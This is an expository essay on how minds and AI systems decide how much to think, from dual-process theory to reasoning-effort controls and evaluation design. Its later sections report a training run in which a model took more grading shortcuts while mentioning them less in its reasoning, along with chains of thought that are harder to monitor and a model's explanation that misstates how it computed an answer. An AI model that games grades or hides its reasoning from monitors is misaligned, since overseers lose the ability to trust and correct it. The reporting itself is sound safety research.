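Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many modes a mind with limited time should have. Ideally, it would decide how much to think about each problem individually, but that decision can be harder than the problem itself. A shortcut is to choose among only a few systems that do different amounts of computation. Dual-process theory is the special case with two systems.

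The study covered two settings: a single choice between two options, and planning several moves ahead when the result of each move depends partly on chance. The best number of mental systems depended on how varied the tasks were and how much time and effort it took to choose between systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but made more mistakes, and the other was slow but accurate.

The help desk shows why variety matters. The table changes only the share of familiar calls.

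| Familiar calls | Always fast | Always slow | Perfect choice | Gain from having both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.810 | 0.850 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.910 | 0.064 |
| 99% | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.948 | 0.005 |

If identifying the type of call carries a penalty of 0.01, having both modes is worthwhile when 80% of calls are familiar but not when 99% are.

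A third mode would usually add less than the second did. A quick check that takes 0.05 and does as well as slow thinking on half of the new faults would save 0.05 on one call in ten, or 0.005 per call on average. If choosing among three modes takes even 0.01 more than choosing between two, the quick check isn't worth having. The same argument applies more strongly to 93 modes.

*A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) concludes that there is a "plausible range of conditions" in which having one fast and one slow system is best. Having two systems could therefore be a sensible adaptation, but the result doesn't show that people's lives fall within that range. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths treat such results as hypotheses to test on people and then revise.

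The systems in this work also differ in how much computation they do. A single mechanism that can run for either a short or a long time would count as two systems. The result is therefore compatible with the view that deliberation is repeated intuition, and it doesn't show that the slow mode has to use symbols.

### What one more step of thinking is worth

The technician in the example chooses once and then sticks to it, but someone who is thinking can also stop at any point. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with costs and benefits. They called its net benefit the value of computation. In its simplest form, the value of a computation *c* is

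$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best action after } c] - \text{value of the best action now} - \text{cost}(c).$$

Suppose a technician thinks there is a 70% chance that a cable is loose and a 30% chance that the router is broken. If correct advice is worth 1, telling the caller to check the cable is worth 0.7. Diagnosing the fault would reveal the true cause but take effort worth 0.10, so its value is 1 − 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.20, and it's worth doing. If the technician were already 95% sure about the cable, the value would be 1 − 0.95 − 0.10 = −0.05, and the diagnosis would not be worth doing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the general rule that thinking should stop when no computation has a positive value.

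Thinking has value here only if it might change what someone does. If restarting the router would fix either fault, there is no point in the technician working out which one it is, even if they are very uncertain.

The simple formula is flawed because it counts only a step's immediate effect. Someone who needs the exact value of 17 × 24 gains nothing from 17 × 20 = 340 alone, so by this formula they should never begin. Russell and Wefald's full definition also counts the later steps that the first one makes possible. In chess, trying out a move changes the estimate of how good it is and also opens up new lines to explore. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) makes the same point about search in general.

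But taking every later step into account means planning all of one's thinking in advance, which is usually far too much work. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a little of this planning can still work better than either doing none or trying to do it perfectly. Programs that judge each computation only by its immediate benefit have outperformed programs that don't judge their computations at all.

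People may avoid most of the calculation by learning from experience. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a theory in which people use features of a problem to predict how well each strategy would do and how long it would take. They then choose the strategy with the highest expected reward after subtracting the value of the time it takes. Lieder's experiments support the idea that people learn to do this. Those who initially thought too little for the task learned to think more, and those who thought too much learned to think less.

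People also get fairly close to the best strategy. In planning tasks, Lieder and Griffiths report, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, and their strategy matched the best one about 55% of the time. People sometimes think too much, though psychologists have often concluded that they think too little. When they had to judge whether more dots were moving left or right, and could earn more by answering quickly, they collected too much evidence first.

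*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses the same idea to explain why people seem error-prone to psychologists but remarkably efficient to computer scientists. Limited computing power could account for both impressions. However, almost any mistake looks reasonable if thinking takes enough effort. Researchers can set a price on thinking in a laboratory game, but they have no direct way to measure the effort it takes in everyday life.

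### Habit and planning

Neuroscientists have studied a similar choice in rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food, or because pressing was rewarded in the past. To find out which, experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some, and then see whether the rat still presses. Moderately trained rats press less, but rats trained for longer often keep pressing.

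Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained this in 2005 by supposing that the brain estimates the value of pressing in two ways. When planning, it looks ahead from the lever to the food to what the food is worth now. When acting from habit, it uses only a running estimate of how rewarding pressing has been. Using this estimate takes almost no effort, but when the food becomes unattractive, the estimate doesn't change until the rat presses again and experiences the result.

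On this theory, planning and habit each produce an estimate with a measure of its uncertainty, and the more certain estimate controls what the rat does. Planning is more certain at first because it makes better use of a few experiences. But it has to simplify when looking ahead, and more training doesn't remove the errors this causes. If the payoff from one press varies with a standard deviation of 1, habit's estimate, the average of *n* presses, has an error of about 1/√*n*. If planning's error stays at 0.2, habit becomes more certain after 25 presses.

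The theory also predicts that planning will keep control of actions close to the reward for longer, since looking only one step ahead introduces less error. This fits experiments in which even heavily trained rats stopped approaching the food tray after the food had become unattractive.

However, choosing the more certain estimate saves no effort, since the brain must have planned before it can compare the two. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati and colleagues addressed this with a model that calculates the value of computation from habit's stored estimates alone. If those estimates are certain, or one action is valued far above the others, planning is unlikely to change the choice and the rat acts at once. Otherwise it plans if the likely improvement outweighs the delay.

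People also combine planning and habit within a single decision. Keramati and colleagues found in 2016 that people planned a few steps ahead and used habit to judge what came after, and that they planned fewer steps when they had less time. AlphaZero similarly searches some moves ahead, then uses its network to estimate who will win from there.

### Detecting a conflict with an answer nobody has worked out

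Dual-process theorists have the same difficulty with timing. On the standard account, people who avoid the bat-and-ball trap start to deliberate because they notice that their first answer, 10 cents, conflicts with the right one, 5 cents. De Neys objects that they would already have to have deliberated to notice the conflict, because on that account only deliberation could give them the right answer.

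De Neys argues that several ways out of this circle fail. One is to suppose that people always deliberate a little, just enough to notice a conflict. But if a little deliberation is enough to find the answer 5 cents, the more demanding kind isn't needed, and if it isn't enough, 10 cents has nothing to conflict with. Another is to add a third system to compare the answers, but it would still have to wait for deliberation to produce one. It would be consistent to say that people start deliberating only when someone prompts them or intuition offers no answer, but then nobody would correct the answer 10 cents unprompted, and some people do.

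De Neys's solution depends on his view that intuition often suggests both answers. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mostly on practice, and the person's uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|.$$

When *U* rises above some threshold, the person deliberates. Deliberation can strengthen or weaken either intuition, and the person stops when *U* falls back below the threshold.

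One of his examples is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large one has nine out of a hundred. The small tray gives a better chance (10% against 9%), but many people prefer the large one because it has more red marbles.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, "large tray" has a strength of 0.8, and "small tray" has a strength of 0.3 because the person rarely uses fractions. Then *U* = 0.5, and they choose the large tray without deliberating. For someone more used to fractions, "small tray" might have a strength of 0.6. Then *U* = 0.8, and they start to deliberate. If comparing the fractions reduces the strength of "large tray" to 0.2, *U* falls to 0.6, and they stop deliberating and choose the small tray.

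This avoids the circle and explains why people can feel slightly unsure about a wrong answer and still give it. But rival intuitions aren't the only way to avoid the circle, which arises only if people have to detect a conflict with a particular answer. They could also learn that prices in puzzles tend to be traps, or notice that their first answer feels weak, without having another answer in mind. De Neys's formula already allows for weak answers, since a single intuition with a strength of 0.2 gives *U* = 0.8.

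The formula also leaves out the stakes. De Neys illustrates it with a customer called Steve, who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally and has to think hard about which to have for dessert. By the value of computation, Steve should just take one, since he will be equally happy either way. Many people do agonise over such choices, so De Neys may be right that uncertainty makes people think, but uncertainty alone does not determine when they should.

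### How AI systems set their reasoning effort

A language model has the same problem, since it can't determine whether a chain of thought would change its answer before writing one. AI developers have tried letting the user decide whether the model should write one, basing the decision on the kind of task or the model's confidence, and training a model to decide.

OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, have a setting called reasoning effort. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, varied this setting on tests of social understanding, using models that are now fairly old. On questions about what one character thinks another thinks, o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort and 69% at its highest. On two other tests, the setting hardly mattered.

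Limits on the length of reasoning were also hard to set in advance. The best limit for Qwen3-32B was about 2,000 tokens on one test and 1,000 on another. On the hardest questions, with four layers of beliefs about beliefs, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Always choosing the right mode would have given 146 correct answers, compared with 107 for always reasoning. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the questions were multiple-choice, but it suggests that using one mode for every question loses many correct answers.

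Choosing a mode by the kind of task takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to judge each case. *DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. These agents mostly write search queries and choose pages to open. One agent, MiroThinker, got 63.1% of questions right when it reasoned before every action. Skipping the reasoning before opening pages made almost no difference (64.1%), but skipping it before writing queries cut the score to 57.3%. The test had only 103 questions, so the drop amounts to six questions, though a second model also lost six. A system based on this finding ran up to 3.28 times as fast with similar accuracy.

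A fast model's confidence can give a more precise signal. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested this with the computer game Doom. Small networks chose an action, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, in one step and gave a probability for it. A larger reasoning model then took over the decisions the small network was least confident about. Bailo used separate games to choose the small network and the share of its decisions to hand over. Compared with handing over decisions at random, this gained 13 percentage points, or 8 points when the options were shuffled. Bailo attributes about half of the gain to the reasoning.

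Each small network handed over the 30% of decisions it was least confident about. How much this helped depended on how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which good accuracy didn't guarantee. Five of the networks were right 54% to 60% of the time, but the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one ranged from 60% to 89%. Good calibration doesn't guarantee it either, because a network that is 60% confident about everything and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding what to hand over.

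The network with the best signal, at 89%, had confidence levels that were good at showing which kinds of situation it handled badly. It was right about nearly all fights and none of the exits, and its confidence was higher for fights. Within one kind of situation, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out the mistakes.

The advantage was much less clear in live play, where the game continued while the larger model thought for up to about 12 seconds. None of the versions reached the exit in 33 games. Players explored more and opened more doors when they stuck to a plan from the larger model, but they also did so when the plan was just a fixed command to explore. The fixed command got them killed more often. The larger model also mistook ordinary doors for locked ones because the game's description didn't distinguish between them, and more thinking couldn't make up for the missing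 information.

Training gets around the problem that De Neys describes, because the developers know the right answers and can compare the model's performance with and without reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models in this way in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024). The reward for writing a chain of thought was

$$\log p(\text{right answer with the chain}) - \log p(\text{right answer without it}) - \gamma \times \text{length},$$

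where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer and γ is the price of a token. If γ is 0.001 and the chain raises *p* from 5% to 90%, it is worth writing up to about 2,900 tokens. If the model was already 95% likely to be right and the chain raises this to 99%, it is worth only about 40. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) reports that models trained on this reward learned to write shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. In effect, they learned to predict when thinking would pay, as people do in Lieder's theory.

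A separate model can also be trained to steer the reasoning model, which is left unchanged. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that reads the reasoning at paragraph breaks and decides whether to let it continue, make it more concise, skip ahead or stop. Training rewarded shorter reasoning only when the answer was right, by giving a bonus to correct attempts that were shorter than other correct ones and the same penalty to wrong answers of any length.

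| Test, with a reasoning model of seven billion weights | No thinking | Full thinking | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| competition maths (MATH-500) | 79.4%, 699 tokens | 85.2%, 2,857 tokens | 88.0%, 1,644 tokens |
| harder competition maths (AIME 2024) | 40.0%, 4,134 tokens | 50.0%, 10,570 tokens | 56.7%, 5,899 tokens |
| graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 29.3%, 2,084 tokens | 32.8%, 5,349 tokens | 42.4%, 2,234 tokens |

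Across all the tests, the controller raised this model's accuracy by an average of 4.7 points and shortened its output by 53.3%. The gain on AIME comes from only two more problems solved out of 30. With a reasoning model of 32 billion weights, average accuracy on the maths and science tests was almost the same as with full thinking (62.1% against 62.3%), but the output was still 46% shorter. The reduction in length therefore seems more dependable than the gain in accuracy.

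Controlling another model's thinking also seems to be a separate skill. When Wen and colleagues used a general model with 552 billion weights as the controller, accuracy was 7.6 points lower than with their trained controller, which has four billion. But they count only the tokens the reasoning model writes, not the computation needed to run the controller. That computation would be negligible next to a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of weights, though it could offset much of the saving for one with seven billion.

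A system that chooses well may also think more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave AI agents built on three frontier models an explicit step for deciding what work to do next. At the main budgets, these agents outperformed agents without the step in every comparison across four benchmarks. They also kept improving as their budget grew, often after the others had stopped. Some of their advantage may come from extra computation rather than better choices, because they used more of their budget. But the agents without the step had the same budget and often left more of it unused.

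## What this means for designing and testing AI systems

An agent can decide during a task how much to think, but the people who build it must first decide which modes it will have. For example, an online shop refunds anything a customer returns within 28 days of delivery. A customer writes that they ordered a kettle on 3 March, received it on 9 March and sent it back on 2 April. The shop should refund the customer, because 2 April is 24 days after delivery. Someone who counts from the order date gets 30 days and wrongly refuses.

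### Three ways to build the refund system

The shop could give every message to one language model that can write out its reasoning or skip it. For the kettle, the model might write that 28 days from 9 March is 6 April, and that 2 April is earlier. It can also handle cases the policy doesn't cover, such as a customer who returned the kettle late after a month in hospital. The shop can turn the reasoning off for simple messages. When the reasoning is on, the shop pays for every token and waits while the model writes. The model sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake, which a supervisor can find by reading the steps.

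The model could instead pick the dates out of the message and pass them to a small program that counts the days and applies the rule. Mathematicians divide the work similarly when a language model writes a proof and Lean checks it. The program never miscounts, and the shop can test it separately on every pair of dates in a year. But somebody has to write the rule, and the rule makes no exception for the customer in hospital. A model can write the program itself, as the best ARC systems do, but then somebody has to check it. If the model gives the program 3 March instead of 9 March, the program will correctly count 30 days and refuse the refund. The supervisor can easily spot this mistake by looking at the dates that went in, but still can't see why the model took the wrong one.

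The cheapest choice is a small model that picks from a fixed list of options and writes nothing. It reads the message and gives each option a probability in one pass, say 93% for paying, 5% for refusing and 2% for asking a member of staff. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls these System 1 decision models and recommends them for jobs like filtering spam or choosing which tool an agent should use. They take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. Roitman adds that these gaps depend heavily on the models and the hardware. An agent that makes 20 small choices during a task would spend 40 seconds on them at two seconds each, but only one second at 50 milliseconds each.

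A fast model can choose only from the options on its list, and it gives the supervisor probabilities without reasons. The supervisor can check these probabilities against what happened later. About nine in ten of the decisions with a probability near 90% should turn out to be right. The supervisor can also reorder the options or add one that nobody should choose. If the model prefers a refund to a replacement, neither change should reverse that preference. Roitman lists sensitivity to both changes among the known weaknesses of such models.

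Roitman also describes language models as typical System 2 machines because they produce text one token at a time, while Sun classes them as intuitive. Neither label fits the refund system well, because the same language model can reply "yes" at once or, with reasoning turned on, write intermediate steps first. With reasoning off, a large language model does the fast model's job more slowly and at a higher price.

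### What a single score hides

Suppose the shop is choosing between two language models, and each scores 80% on a 200-question test with reasoning turned on. Half of the questions ask for a fact, and half need several steps.

| | A, reasoning off | A, reasoning on | B, reasoning off | B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 factual questions | 90 right | 90 right | 80 right | 82 right |
| 100 questions with several steps | 30 right | 70 right | 76 right | 78 right |
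| all questions | 60% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| tokens per question | 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |

Both models score 80%, but Model A needs its written steps for the harder half of the test, while Model B hardly needs them. Each additional right answer takes 9,900 extra tokens with A and 99,000 with B. The steps don't help A on the easier half, so if the shop turned on A's reasoning only for questions with several steps, A would still score 80% and would use about 1,010 tokens per question on average.

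The supervisor can also use the comparison to decide how much to rely on the written steps. A's steps evidently help produce its answers, but B could have reached most of its answers without writing anything, so its steps may not contribute to them.

Even this table doesn't separate gains from losses. B's two extra right answers on the harder questions could mean two gains and no losses, or 20 gains and 18 losses. Qwen3-32B's results on beliefs about beliefs were closer to the second case. Anyone who publishes such results should therefore report both counts. They should also run each question several times, since a model's answer can change between runs.

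Turning the reasoning off is an imperfect test of intuition, because a model can still write steps inside its answer unless testers limit the answer's length. A model that has always trained with a chain of thought may also do worse without one because it hasn't been trained to answer directly. Ku and colleagues connect such cases to an old distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A low score with reasoning off shows poor performance, but the network might do better in one pass if it were trained to.

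Mistakes can also reveal which mode a system is using. Ku and colleagues describe experiments by Thomas McCoy and others in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. Someone who counts one letter at a time finds 29 as easy as 30, so GPT-4's errors look like quick guesses that lean towards familiar numbers. An average score over all the lists would not show this.

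Splitting results by kind of task also helps people decide when to trust a model's rating of its own work. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other scales. On tasks that took a lot of reasoning, the effort rating was the best guide to whether the answer was wrong. On tasks that mostly required recall, ability and confidence were better guides. When the researchers sorted the tasks by subject, such as coding or science, they found no clear match between subjects and ratings. The split that matters seems to be whether a task demands reasoning or recall, and a subject like science includes questions of both kinds.

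### Labelling questions by the mode they need

Labeling each test question with the mode it needs would be useful. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes some way toward this by relating what AI systems can do to human cognitive abilities. But abilities are not the same as modes, and a question that tests reasoning in people may test memory in a model that has seen a similar one.

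Whether a question calls for intuition or explicit reasoning depends on who is answering. GPT-4 mostly didn't need the written steps that GPT-3 needed for trick sums, yet it usually failed to count 29 letters, which most children can do if they go slowly. People who label questions by how they would solve them will often get the label wrong for a machine.

A label could instead record how a particular model did on a question. Testers might ask each question ten times with reasoning and ten times without. They would label it "solved at once" if the model was right at least nine times without reasoning, "needs steps" if it was rarely right without reasoning but nearly always right with it, and "steps hurt" if it did worse with reasoning. Repeating this for every new model would be expensive, but it would show how the labels change. If a tenth of the questions moved from "needs steps" to "solved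 at once" in a year, that would measure how fast networks are learning to answer directly what used to take explicit reasoning.

Labels like these cover only the questions that benchmarks already contain. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that present benchmarks largely miss functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as judging one's own thinking, switching flexibly between tasks and continuing to learn over a lifetime. If they are right, the tests leave out much of what makes human intuition useful. The right behavioural test could probably detect any function that really shapes behaviour, but nobody has designed enough of these tests. Mineault and colleagues say that the large brain-recording datasets that might teach machines these functions don't exist yet either.

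### Right answers by the wrong route

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She made the argument in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* She considers machines a kind of alien intelligence and thinks researchers should study them with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either.

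Her warning example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden. Hans had been stopping his tapping when people's expressions changed. Because his answers were right, a test that scored only answers could not have exposed this method.

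Mitchell draws six principles from such cases in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, and two of them apply directly to telling intuition from explicit reasoning. Testers should design experiments to rule out other strategies that would give the same answers, and they should vary the questions in ways that wouldn't trouble someone who had the ability. She and Martha Lewis varied letter puzzles in this way. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. They then swapped some letters in the alphabet. For example, if *t* and *m* trade places, the answer becomes *pqrm*. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied on the familiar order of the letters.

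In another study, Mitchell's group gave simple ARC-style puzzles to people and to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini, and asked for both the answer grid and the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules often used the digits that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, for example by checking which number was larger. The digits were only a code for the colours, which people saw directly in a picture.

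A rule about digits is reasonable, since a model that receives digits has no reason to ignore them, and several rules may fit the same few examples. But Mitchell points out that a model with the digit rule will fail on the next puzzle if somebody changes the digit code, and that this can't be predicted from its score on the first puzzle. Scores can also be too low. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its size.

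Mitchell's evidence comes from models that are now old, and newer ones have nearly solved the tests that o3 struggled with. This weakens any claim about what models can't do, but not her argument about method, because a model that scores 100% leaves testers no errors to examine. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a related complaint in an August 2026 *Science* article, which argues that the old test of whether a machine can pass for a human still influences how people think about advanced AI. Passing for a human is a weak test of a system's mode of intelligence, because a system can appear to reason without doing so, as the horse Clever Hans appeared to add.

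### The reasons that people and models give

Mitchell's group also found that the rule a model stated nearly always described the grid it produced, even when both were wrong. She takes this as evidence that the rule helped to produce the grid. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model might have found the grid some other way and then described it. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which happened.

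In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, reaches its answers. Each unit in a language model does many unrelated jobs, which makes the units hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute with 30 million simpler units, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, then tested their account by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

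When Claude added 36 and 59, it used several routes at once. One estimated the sum, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get a number near 92. Another used only the last digits. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

The same feature was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. To complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, 1995, which it seemed to get by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the feature helped cause the prediction, and the model was doing arithmetic.

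When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same parallel routes, not the procedure Claude had described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums by itself.

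People do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left, while 40% chose the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe why they did something, so they rely on common beliefs about why people do such things. In several experiments, people who had only heard the situation described gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Claude's account of how it did addition also came from what people generally say about addition.

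Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on when and what they are asked. People who think aloud while solving a problem report their thoughts fairly accurately. They make mistakes mainly when they have to explain afterwards, or when the process never reached their attention. On this view, someone multiplying 17 by 24 aloud would report their thinking reliably, but a shopper explaining a choice of stockings would not.

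A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes reflects the model's internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in steps, they could see features for the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a wrong hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer.

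Whether a model's written steps need to match how it reached its answer depends on what people use the steps for. A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is correct even if the model found it in a way the proof doesn't show. But a shop that wants to know whether its system refuses refunds because of customers' surnames can't find out by checking the arithmetic in the stated reasons. The arithmetic may be right, and the surname may still have decided which claims the system checked more closely.

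### When training changes what the model writes

Training can also make a model's written reasoning match its actual process less closely. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

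If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have thought the training had worked. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, such talk stayed about the same, so the penalty is the most likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

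Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings are to be expected if networks, as they improve, learn to do internally the steps they used to write out. They also give testers a safety reason to run models with reasoning turned off, because the more a model can do that way, the less of its thinking is sure to appear in its written reasoning.

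### Records and looking inside

People can check stated reasoning step by step, so they can trust a checked proof without knowing whether earlier proofs were right. To decide whether to trust a judgement with no stated steps, they have to look at how often earlier judgements were right. If the shop's fast model makes no mistakes on 300 claims picked at random, the shop can be about 95% confident that the model gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 claims without a mistake.

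A record is also reliable only for cases like those in it, so the record on kettles is little help if the shop starts selling plane tickets. The shop also has to find out about the mistakes. Customers complain when it wrongly refuses a refund but not when it wrongly pays one. This is one of Hogarth's wicked environments, so staff have to check a random sample of the payments too.

The other way to judge unstated thinking is to examine the network. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore taken two steps, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, without writing either down. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that worked alongside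 these steps. Without such evidence, nobody could tell whether the model had remembered the answer or reasoned its way to it.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic estimated at the time that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words. The substitute network also matches the original imperfectly, so each account is a guess until somebody tests it on the real model.

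Since then, researchers have largely stopped trying to explain networks completely and have looked for tools that are useful sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar change at Anthropic. One newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers and may never write down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate results of a model's reasoning, though they caution that this is an early result.

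Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already built on tools that turn a network's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, people who depend on a network's unwritten judgement are much like a hospital that depends on an experienced nurse. They can ask for reasons, but they have to look at how often the judgement has been right.
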